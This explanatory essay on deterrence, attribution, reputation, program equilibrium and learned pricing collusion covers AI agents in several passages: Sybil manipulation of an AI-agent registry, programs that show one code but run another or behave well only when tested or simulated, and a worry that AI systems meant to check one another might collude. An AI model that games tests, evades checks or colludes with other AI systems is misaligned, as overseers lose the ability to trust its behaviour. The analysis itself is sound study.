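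Some attackers plant evidence against someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate the others, it prefers to imitate those that are more aggressive, easier to mimic, easier to detect or easier to identify. An attacker that is easy to detect or identify is a good one to frame because it usually leaves clear traces, so a signal that points to it is convincing.

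### Better evidence can weaken deterrence

Four kinds of improvement in the evidence never increase attacks in this model:

- *Detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute correctly.* The guilty party faces more retaliation, and nobody else becomes less suspect.
- *Reducing false alarms.* Each remaining alarm is stronger evidence of guilt, and an attack raises the chance of an alarm by more.
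- *Detecting more attacks of every kind, with the same accuracy in naming the attacker.* This has the same effect on incentives as reducing false alarms, because only the ratio of real detections to false alarms affects how suspicious an alarm is.
- *Missing an attack instead of misattributing it.* If an attack by A produces a signal that would not lead to retaliation against A anyway, missing it does not embolden A. The signal then becomes better evidence against others.

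Detecting more attacks can do harm when the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia are potential attackers and Iran, the defender, needs 75% confidence in who attacked before retaliating. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes another third for Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. A signal pointing to Saudi Arabia is therefore conclusive, while one pointing to Israel is correct 76% of the time. Iran retaliates after either signal, so Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%.

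Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. At the old attack rates, a signal naming Saudi Arabia would be right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of these extra attacks look like Israeli ones, so a signal naming Israel is now right 62% of the time, down from before. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and both countries attack whenever they can.

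More certainty can also backfire, even with one attacker. Suppose an alarm sounds in 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there is no attack. The attacker gains 1/3 from an attack, and the defender needs 50% confidence to retaliate. In equilibrium the attacker attacks 25% of the time, so half of all alarms follow a real attack. Now suppose the defender learns to recognise code that proves guilt, and finds it in 25% of attacks. Another 50% of attacks set off only the ordinary alarm.

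The proof alone does not deter an attack, because a 1/4 chance of retaliation does not outweigh a gain of 1/3. The ordinary alarm is also weaker evidence of an attack than before, since a real attack might have revealed the code instead. The attacker can attack a third of the time before that alarm is right half the time. The defender therefore suffers more attacks even though it has strictly better information. It also retaliates more accurately, so it is worse off overall only if attacks do enough harm.

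In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use the milder weapon instead of the one attackers feared.

These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement could only help the defender.

### Fixing the response before the attack

A defender that decides whether to retaliate only after an attack ignores deterrence, because the attack has already happened. If it could commit to a retaliation policy beforehand, it would take deterrence into account. Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker attacks no more often with this commitment than without it, and usually less often. The committed defender retaliates more after some signals but may retaliate less after others.

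In the paper's example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time and gains either 1/4 or 1, with equal probability. A strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one. A weak signal is equally likely either way, so retaliating after it does not deter attacks. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker takes every opportunity. With commitment, the defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. This deters attacks that would gain only 1/4, so the chance that a weak signal follows a real attack falls from a half to a quarter.

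Commitment therefore shifts retaliation towards the most informative evidence. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga recommends a very aggressive response once the evidence meets a standard of proof, but says that "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off". The extra retaliation should also focus on attackers it can influence, rather than on adversaries that would attack regardless, however aggressive they are.

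### When one agent barely affects the evidence

In a large group, the evidence may hardly depend on what any one agent does. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this dependence with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists devised to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person. Signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if changing one agent's action can raise the probability of any event to at most e^ε times its original value, plus γ. When ε and γ are both close to zero, one agent's deviation barely changes the probabilities of the signals.

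If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then in equilibrium no agent can have an immediate gain from deviating greater than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

This is because an agent's average future payoff also lies between 0 and 1, so a deviation that shifts the signal probabilities by so little can lower the expected future payoff by at most about ε + γ. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is again the weight of the future relative to the present. In the game between A and B, payoffs run from −1 to 2, so the gain of 1 from defecting is a third of the range. To deter that gain at δ = 0.9, ε + γ must be at least 0.037.

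As a group grows, ε + γ often tends to zero. If the agents see only a noisy tally of how many took each action, the limit on deviation gains falls roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The same happens when many small firms watch one noisy market price. For a fixed δ, every period's play then approaches a one-shot equilibrium. With private signals, it approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which agents may coordinate through related signals but can still gain almost nothing by deviating today. This rules out both cooperation in a large prisoner's dilemma and any equilibrium that uses future punishments to keep agents in an outcome worse than the one-shot equilibria.

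The theorem leaves open whether large groups can cooperate. It has little force if δ rises with the number of agents or if monitoring improves as the group grows. It also excludes games in which one agent can greatly affect another's payoff, because the victim's payoff would then be an informative signal. For example, a marketplace with a million traders can still consist of pairs in which each trader knows who cheated it.

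Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss a case in which an alarm sounds if any agent defects. Without noise, the alarm can support cooperation in a group of any size. But if each of 1,000 agents defects by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that all the others cooperate in a given period is about one in 23,000, so a single agent's defection almost never changes whether the alarm sounds.

Random audits are more promising. If observers see the actions of k randomly chosen agents out of n, ε is 0 and γ is k/n. With 1,000 agents and δ = 0.99, one audit per period can deter only gains below about a tenth of the payoff range. Deterring a gain of a third of that range takes at least four audits per period. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits with individual sanctions come close to the best possible results for any monitoring of the same capacity. Collective punishment fails in large groups unless the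 agents' patience grows exponentially with the group's size.

The Quebec maple syrup cartel succeeds with more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and can impound a violator's syrup, instead of relying on the fear of a price war.

### Reports from neighbours

When only a few agents see a deviation, the others must hear about it before they can help punish it. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers agents in a fixed network who see only their neighbours' moves and can send messages only to them. A folk theorem holds if and only if the network is *2-connected*, meaning that removing any one agent leaves the rest connected. Benso credits the "only if" part to Renault and Tomala.

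A chain of three agents, A–B–C, fails the test. C learns about A only from B, so it cannot independently check an accusation. B could invent a deviation by A or conceal a real one. A hub that passes on all reports in a larger group creates the same weakness.

In a 2-connected network, any two agents lie on a common loop, so news can reach each of them from two directions. Benso's protocol uses this to expose lies. Every message carries a fresh random number, which the sender's neighbours see. Suppose four agents form a ring, A–B–C–D, and B falsely tells C that A has cheated. A also receives B's message and sends the message's number to C through D. C rejects the accusation when this number matches the one it received from B. Once a true report has reached everyone, the agents punish the deviator for a limited time and then reward those who punished it.

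The protocol allows up to 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) periods for news to spread, where m is the length of the network's longest loop. For a ring of ten agents, this is 120 periods. As with Radner's long reviews, a punishment delayed that long deters only very patient agents. The theorem also assumes that messages are free and that at most one agent deviates at a time, so it does not cover two neighbours who lie together.

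### Strangers with records

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can rely on records of past behaviour. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies a large population in which strangers play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Before choosing, each agent sees a random sample of its partner's past actions towards others. A few agents follow a fixed strategy whether or not it benefits them.

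Older theories of community enforcement break down when a few agents always defect. In one of these theories, an agent that suffers a defection starts to defect against everyone, so defection eventually spreads back to the agent that started it. A single agent that always defects is enough to set off this spread, so the threat of it no longer deters anyone.

Whether records help depends on when defection is most tempting. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the gain from defecting against a defector. If g is greater than l, agents have more reason to defect against partners with good records than against those with bad ones. A habitual defector is therefore treated better than an agent with a good record, and in the main model's only equilibrium, all uncommitted agents defect.

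Cooperation can survive if an agent gains more by defecting against a defector (l) than against a cooperator (g), and if each agent sees at least two of its partner's past actions. Agents cooperate when they see no defections and defect when they see two or more. When they see exactly one, they defect with some probability. Defecting damages an agent's own record, and the resulting loss is the same whoever the partner is, but the gain from defecting rises with the chance that the partner will defect. Agents are therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting only when they see a single defection.

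The type of record also matters:

| What an agent sees of its partner's past encounters | When cooperation can survive |
|---|---|
| The partner's actions | g < l |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | g < (1 + l)/2 |
| Both sides' actions | g < (1 + l)/2 |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | In every prisoner's dilemma |

The last kind of record contains less information than the one before it, but it works best because it hides retaliation. An agent that punishes a defector has itself defected, and under the other kinds of record this can count against it later.

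In the second row, each defection leaves a blemish on the records of both the defector and the victim. When g is above (1 + l)/2, future partners must respond to a blemish by defecting more than half the time to deter defection. Each defection then leads to more than one further defection on average, and cooperation breaks down. In the game between A and B, g and l are both 1, which is exactly on the boundary in the first three rows, so small changes in the payoffs would determine whether such records are enough.

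Records also depend on honest reporting. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes how eBay sellers who received bad ratings retaliated by rating the buyers badly. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers receive ratings.

Even honest records may not be enough to sustain cooperation in very large groups. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a population whose members are paired at random and where some players may never cooperate. If players are anonymous, cooperation is impossible in large groups under fairly general conditions. Making identities observable does not help much if the group is very large relative to the players' patience. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but members then lose some opportunities to trade.

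### New names and cheap copies

A bad record deters an agent only if the agent cannot discard it. If A can defect, leave and return under a new name, its future is never worse than a newcomer's. When the other agents treat newcomers as well as they treat everyone else, A gains 1 from each defection and loses nothing.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that considerable cooperation can still emerge when agents can easily change names, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established agents. In the example game, a newcomer might have to cooperate once while an established partner defects. This is the same punishment as in the penal code for A and B and requires the same patience, but honest newcomers suffer it too, and they lose more than their partners gain. Wolitzky explains that if agents sometimes make mistakes, the ability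 to change names easily limits average payoffs no matter how patient the agents are.

Software makes new identities especially easy to create. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies the same reasoning to markets for AI agents, where an agent can take the value entrusted to it, abandon its identity and build another. It adds that software can automate creating and coordinating many identities. One party can use these identities to vouch for itself, which is known as a Sybil attack.

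ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents, has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread Sybil-style manipulation of its ratings on all three blockchains it examined. A single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to fabricate a reputation. According to *AgentValve* (2026), removing the feedback of suspect reviewers leaves between 15.8% and 86.8% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain. On such a registry, a good rating is weak evidence of past conduct, and losing it is hardly a punishment.

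The proposed remedies are meant to make extra identities useless. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends grouping reviewers by the source of their funds and capping each group's influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every identity to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner.

Ties to an owner would also make attribution easier. Suppose an owner runs ten identical copies of an agent, and the evidence shows only that one of them attacked. Each copy has a 10% chance of being guilty, so a defender that needs 60% confidence before retaliating would spare them all. If the defender can retaliate against the owner, it does not need to know which copy attacked.

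## Can an agent bind itself in advance to retaliate?

To punish a deviation, an agent must be willing to retaliate and must know when to do so. If it binds itself in advance, for instance by handing the decision to a machine, it no longer has to be willing when the time comes, but it has no better evidence of whether another agent has deviated.

In the one-round game, A and B could each threaten to give up 1 to take 2 away from the other, but neither would want to carry out the threat once the round was over. Suppose each installs a device that it cannot switch off and that retaliates whenever its reading shows that the other defected. If the readings are never wrong, defecting brings 2 − 2 = 0 while cooperating brings 1, so both cooperate and neither device ever retaliates.

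If 5% of readings are wrong, defecting raises the chance of retaliation from 5% to 95%. The expected loss from retaliation rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is still more than the gain of 1 from defecting. But each agent also loses 2 whenever the other's device misfires and 1 whenever its own device misfires. At 5% each, these false alarms reduce the average payoff by 0.15, to 0.85.

| Share of readings that are wrong | Extra expected loss from defecting | Does the threat deter? | Average payoff |
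|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.8 | Yes | 0.85 |
| 20% | 1.2 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.8 | No | Cooperation fails |

The devices don't have to retaliate after every bad reading. With a 5% error rate, retaliating after a random 56% of bad readings is enough to deter defection and raises the average to 0.92. With a 30% error rate, retaliation of this size cannot deter defection, however firmly the agents are bound. When the threat works, every retaliation punishes an agent that cooperated, as in Green and Porter's price wars.

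### Programs that read each other

Agents that are computer programs can have a different kind of evidence, because one program can read another before either acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the text of the others. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

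In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later authors call this program CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate, and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players meet only once, so their patience doesn't matter.

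An agent loses nothing by defecting against a defector, so the threat to do so would be credible without any program. CliqueBot adds a binding promise to cooperate with a copy, even though defecting against the copy would gain 1. In other games, programs can also bind their owners to punishments that hurt the punisher. Tennenholtz's general program compares the texts of all the players. If they match, each player carries out its part of an agreed outcome. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it.

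This gives a folk theorem for a single round. Programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, as in the repeated game.

Visible code can replace visible actions because the code determines the action. To deviate, an agent has to change its code, and the other agent's program can read that change before either agent acts. That program can then respond in the same round, whereas evidence about past actions arrives only after the deviator has gained.

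### Recognising a program that is not a copy

CliqueBot cooperates only with a program that is "byte-for-byte identical" to itself (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). If two programmers each write a CliqueBot but one adds a blank line, the programs defect against each other, which is a false alarm even though each program has read the other perfectly.

A more tolerant program can reason about what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. No program can exploit it, because the proof system proves only true statements.

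Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need the other to act first. The argument uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, if there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists.

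DupocBot may still defect against a program that cooperates with it, if it can't prove in time that the program will cooperate. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs cooperates with everyone except a single named opponent. It cooperates with DupocBot only because its search for a reason to defect fails, and a proof that a search will fail can be longer than the search. Whether DupocBot finds such a proof in time depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

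*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaced proof with simulation. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its choice. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and each simulation above it copies that choice.

A program that always defects against this one gets 2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2ε. With ε = 0.05, that is 0.1, compared with 1 from cooperating. Defecting does no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), such programs in effect simulate a repeated game. The chance of a further simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to δ, which is why the limit on ε matches the threshold of 1/2 for grim trigger.

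With three or more players, the number of simulations can keep growing. In the three-player case, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, because there are two other players to simulate. With ε = 0.05, there are about 600 simulations at the tenth level, and more at each later level.

Analysing arbitrary code has been difficult in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament whose top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models may make this analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of strategic reasoning about code.

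Glass replaced code with plain-language documents. Each document is a strategy, and a language model decides what it implies against a given opponent. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those opponents that would share with it, and the strategy that never shared came last. The method still works when a document is paraphrased, but the model sometimes misreads a cooperative document. With Glass's payoffs, a strategy loses about five times as much when an opponent wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with an opponent.

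### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All these programs work only if the text an agent shows determines what it does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict describes two robots that exchange source code and then each press a button to cooperate or defect. If nothing ties the program's output to the button, a robot can show CliqueBot and press "defect". This is a covert defection, like the one that left no trace in the signals.

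Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whichever action the first player chooses. Then every (pure) program equilibrium has the same outcome as an equilibrium of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Testing a program's behaviour doesn't necessarily help, because a program that detects a test can pass it and then behave differently in the real interaction. Testing therefore deters only if the program cannot tell the two apart. Programs that simulate each other have the same problem, because a program that detected it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game.

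Programs can sustain cooperation with only partial knowledge of one another. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs that received only a noisy signal of which program they faced. Each cooperated if its estimated probability of facing a suitable partner was high enough. Transparency was defined as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. When the required probability was 50%, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 for one kind of signal. The threshold rose to 0.48 when the required probability was 80%, and to full transparency when programs required certainty. Above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation.

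These numbers depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved proof problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues would not always welcome this cooperation, because they worry that AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. Limiting what such systems know about each other could be a safeguard.

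It is unclear how future AI systems could verify one another's commitments. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that large neural networks are not compact programs that another agent can read and reason about. Even if an agent rebuilt itself to be readable, others would have to check that it had not first changed something relevant in its surroundings. A much more capable third party could inspect the agents and vouch for them, but running it might cost more than the agreements are worth. Agents could also rely on chains of trust, in which A trusts B because they share components and B trusts C because of a shared history.

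### Revealing private information on conditions

Agents that can bind themselves may still fail to agree because they have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 gains from attacking it only if it knows which place. Inspectors who came to assess country 2's strength would also find the weak point.

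Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 could guarantee peace by offering 0.6, but would keep only 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so country 1 averages 0.5. It therefore makes the low offer and risks a war.

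A strong country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors. Country 1 would then raise its offer to 0.6, which is no more than country 2 expects from fighting, and could also attack the weak point. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and they go to war even though both would prefer a settlement.

The countries can solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each submits a commitment device that determines what it will reveal and do, depending on the other's device. Under its device, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to offer, say, 0.65 to a strong country 2 and 0.25 to a weak one. Country 1 then averages 0.55, and both types of country 2 also do better than before.

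DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Agents with matching devices reveal their information to one another and carry out an agreed outcome. If one agent submits a different device, the others share information only among themselves and punish the deviator. This arrangement can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every agent, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect while being punished. These outcomes include efficient ones that agents could not reach if disclosures were unverifiable, because some would gain by lying. The theorem assumes that disclosures are verifiable, so agents cannot lie.

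The basic version requires matching devices, as CliqueBot does, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version whose programs simulate one another. A shared source of randomness makes all the simulations stop at the same level, which prevents the number of simulations from exploding when there are three or more players. A deviator can still gain a little because the programs occasionally cooperate unconditionally. If they do so with probability 0.01, the gain is at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff.

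An agent that shows its code may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

### A reputation for justified retaliation

Some agents cannot show their code but can build a record. Two papers from 1982 showed that in the chain-store game, even a small chance that the store is bound to fight can deter competitors, because an unbound store gains by fighting early and being mistaken for a bound one. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds outside information about whether the store is bound. This transparency helps an agent that really is bound, but it works against one that is pretending and weakens its incentive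 to build a reputation, since the truth tends to emerge whatever it does. If the information is accurate enough, full deterrence never develops, however long the game lasts.

A record of fighting also may not show what provoked it. If others see only how often an agent fights, they cannot tell whether it responds to attacks or fights at random. That matters because a threat deters only if the threatened agent expects to be left alone when it complies. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, quote Schelling's example of the threat to shoot if someone takes another step, which needs the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't."

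In their deterrence example, a patient defender faces a new opponent each period. The opponent cooperates or defects, and the defender gets a private signal that is right with probability p. It then either fights or accommodates. Later opponents see whether it fought but never its signals. There is also a small chance that the defender is bound to fight exactly when its signal shows a defection. The opponents' payoffs can be the same as in the game between A and B, with fighting in place of defection by the other side. The defender's payoffs are:

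| | Signal shows cooperation | Signal shows defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Accommodate** | 1 | y |
| **Fight** | x | 0 |

Both x and y lie between 0 and 1, so fighting always costs the defender something. It costs y after a signal of defection and 1 − x after a signal of cooperation. The result depends on which is larger:

- If x + y < 1, justified fighting is cheaper than unprovoked fighting. A sufficiently patient defender is then assured of about p, the payoff it would get by openly binding itself to retaliate.
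- If x + y > 1, unprovoked fighting is cheaper. When opponents think it unlikely that the defender is bound, it gets little more than 1 − p + py, the least they can hold it to.

Let p = 0.95 and y = 0.5. If x = 0.2, unprovoked fighting lowers the defender's payoff by 0.8, and the defender averages about 0.95 rather than 1 because it still fights after the 5% of signals that are false alarms. If x = 0.7, unprovoked fighting lowers its payoff by only 0.3, and its average can fall to about 0.53.

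Suppose the defender skips one fight after a defection and starts one after cooperation instead. Its record looks the same, but it avoids a loss of y and takes a loss of 1 − x. When x + y < 1, this swap lowers its payoff, so opponents can infer that a defender that fights at the expected rate is responding to defection. When x + y > 1, the swap raises its payoff. Opponents then expect an unbound defender to fight cooperators at least as often as defectors, so they have no reason to cooperate.

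The condition seems likely to hold where unprovoked aggression does the aggressor extra harm, such as driving away customers. It could fail where attacking an unprepared opponent is easier than retaliating against a prepared one. The result also requires that opponents either rule out the possibility that the defender is bound to some other rule that produces the same record, such as fighting at random, or consider it much less likely than a rule of justified retaliation.

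### A commitment that others only sometimes see

An agent's commitment influences others only if they know about it. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who choose an AI agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they expect the other side to. Nobody can see which type anyone else is.

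Suppose the payoffs are those from the game between A and B, except that mutual cooperation is worth an extra 2 to a conditional cooperator. Without a moral AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. If a conditional cooperator adopts a visible moral AI while everyone else is still defecting, the adopter gains 3 against another conditional cooperator, who sees the commitment and cooperates, and loses 1 against a selfish person. The adopter therefore gains on average if more than a quarter of the population are conditional cooperators.

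If others see the commitment only with probability ρ, an adopter must still cooperate when the commitment is unseen but gets nothing in return. Ao and Wu show that this divides the cut-off by ρ, provided ρ is high enough. In this example, the cut-off rises from 25% to about 31% at ρ = 0.8. But it falls slightly, to about 24%, if a moral AI leaves its user free to defect 5% of the time, because others still respond to the visible commitment and the user sometimes benefits from defecting.

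A commitment to cooperate with everyone contains no threat, so selfish people can exploit it. In the model, selfish people earn more and become more common until conditional cooperators fall to the cut-off at which nobody adopts the moral AI. When visibility is poor, people stop adopting it sooner, so the decline ends earlier.

Conditional commitments can avoid the problem. If people may refuse to deal with users of an unconstrained AI, then in one equilibrium everyone adopts the moral AI, including selfish people, because others would otherwise refuse to deal with them. But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, since the model also has equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

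### When binding threats go wrong

Two agents may bind themselves to incompatible demands, which the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda compares to the game of Chicken. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, which they share equally if neither commits to a threat. If only one commits, it gets the whole prize. If both commit, both carry out their threats and each loses 4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits one time in nine and gets about 0.44 on average, and both commit in one dispute in 81.

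In response, the agenda proposes a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side refuses a stated split. Both agents would rather accept any split that gives each more than 0.44 than play the original game, but they must still agree on which split. If A commits to demanding 60% and B commits to demanding 50%, their commitments still conflict. Agents from different developers may also be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers have coordinated.

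Commitment can also support extortion, because the threats that protect a fair agreement can enforce an unfair one just as well. If A can bind itself first, it could commit to a program that cooperates with probability 0.55 if B always cooperates, and defects otherwise. B gets 0.1 by always cooperating and at most 0 otherwise, so it cooperates, and A gets 1.45.

One proposed defence against threats is a *surrogate goal*. The target commits to treating the loss of something worthless as seriously as the loss of something it values. A company's software agent might, for example, react to a threat against an empty file as it would to a threat against the customer database. If the empty file is slightly easier to threaten, an extortioner will choose it, and if negotiations fail, the company loses nothing of value. The extortioner has to believe that the agent will act this way. The agent must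 also be no more likely to give in than before, or it will lose more to extortion.

The third danger is an irreversible error. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that the Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger. Such a mechanism can be credible because it is simple enough for outsiders to understand, but that simplicity also makes it bad at recognising misleading signals. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39%.

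Agents can reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation by binding themselves to respond only to strong evidence, as the best commitment does when attribution is uncertain, and by making the response no larger than deterrence requires. An override would also help, but opponents know that an owner who can stop a mistaken retaliation can also stop a justified one. The owner could instead give the override to an outside party that has nothing to gain from leniency and can use it only with evidence that the alarm was false.

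## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to punish?

Some programs retaliate even though nobody wrote a threat into them. A reinforcement-learning program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, repeating actions that have produced high payoffs. It does not reason about equilibria or respond to announcements, so a threat can influence it only after it has cheated and received lower payoffs as a result. Economists have studied such programs mainly because competition law usually targets agreements between firms, and pricing programs can keep prices high without an agreement.

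### Learning from a table of payoffs

Most of the experiments use *Q-learning*, a method that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise, called a state, and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted payoff from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. When the program takes an action, receives a payoff π and reaches a new state, it revises that one cell:

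new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the new state).

The learning rate α is the weight an agent gives its latest experience when it updates an estimate. Suppose A plays the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.15, and its state is what both agents did last time. After mutual cooperation, A's estimate for defecting is 12, and its estimate for cooperating is 10, the value of getting 1 forever. A defects and gets 2, but B retaliates, so the highest estimate in the new state is 8. The estimate for defecting falls to 0.85 × 12 + 0.15 × (2 + 0.9 × 8), or 11.58. If the same thing happens eight times, the estimate falls below 10 and A stops defecting.

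The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by picking one at random, which it does less often over time. Under certain conditions, a single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will find the best strategy. This is not guaranteed when two Q-learners interact, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

### The forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, selling similar but not identical products. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price. It saw both prices from the previous period, so its Q-table had 225 states and 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95, and a session ended once neither program's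 strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range learning settings, this took about 850,000 periods.

The programs consistently learned to charge high prices. On a scale where 0% is the one-shot equilibrium profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, their profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings, and 85% in the setting the paper examines most closely. Profits were 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

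High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting pays. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in response, and the two programs gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average.

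Several other results suggested that this was punishment:

- Programs with no memory, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively. So did impatient ones: at δ = 0.35 the profit gain was only 16%.
- After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period. A system that was merely drifting back to its resting point would have no obvious reason to do this.
- Profits were higher at the learning settings that produced harsher responses.

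Grim trigger never appeared. Programs that explore would set it off by accident, then stay in a price war until they happened to explore their way out together.

The forced price cut became the standard test for learned collusion, and researchers now use it on language models too. Ye ran a version on Q-learners that could see the state of demand before choosing a price. Patient programs again lost more than they gained from undercutting, whatever the size of the cut. Their price wars differed, with prices staying low for a while, often at the competitive level, and then jumping back.

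### Price wars after bad luck

In the 2020 pricing experiment, each program saw the other's price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues removed this information in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020; journal version 2021), which adapts Green and Porter's cartel model. Two programs chose how much to produce, and the market price was a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. Under full collusion, each produces 75 and earns 11,250 on average.

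The programs saw only the last price, and by the paper's measure, nearly half of the possible prices did not reveal what the rival had produced. The programs still achieved 76% of the possible profit gain.

| What the programs saw | Constant demand | Two demand levels (290–310) | Five demand levels (250–350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' output | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Only the price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

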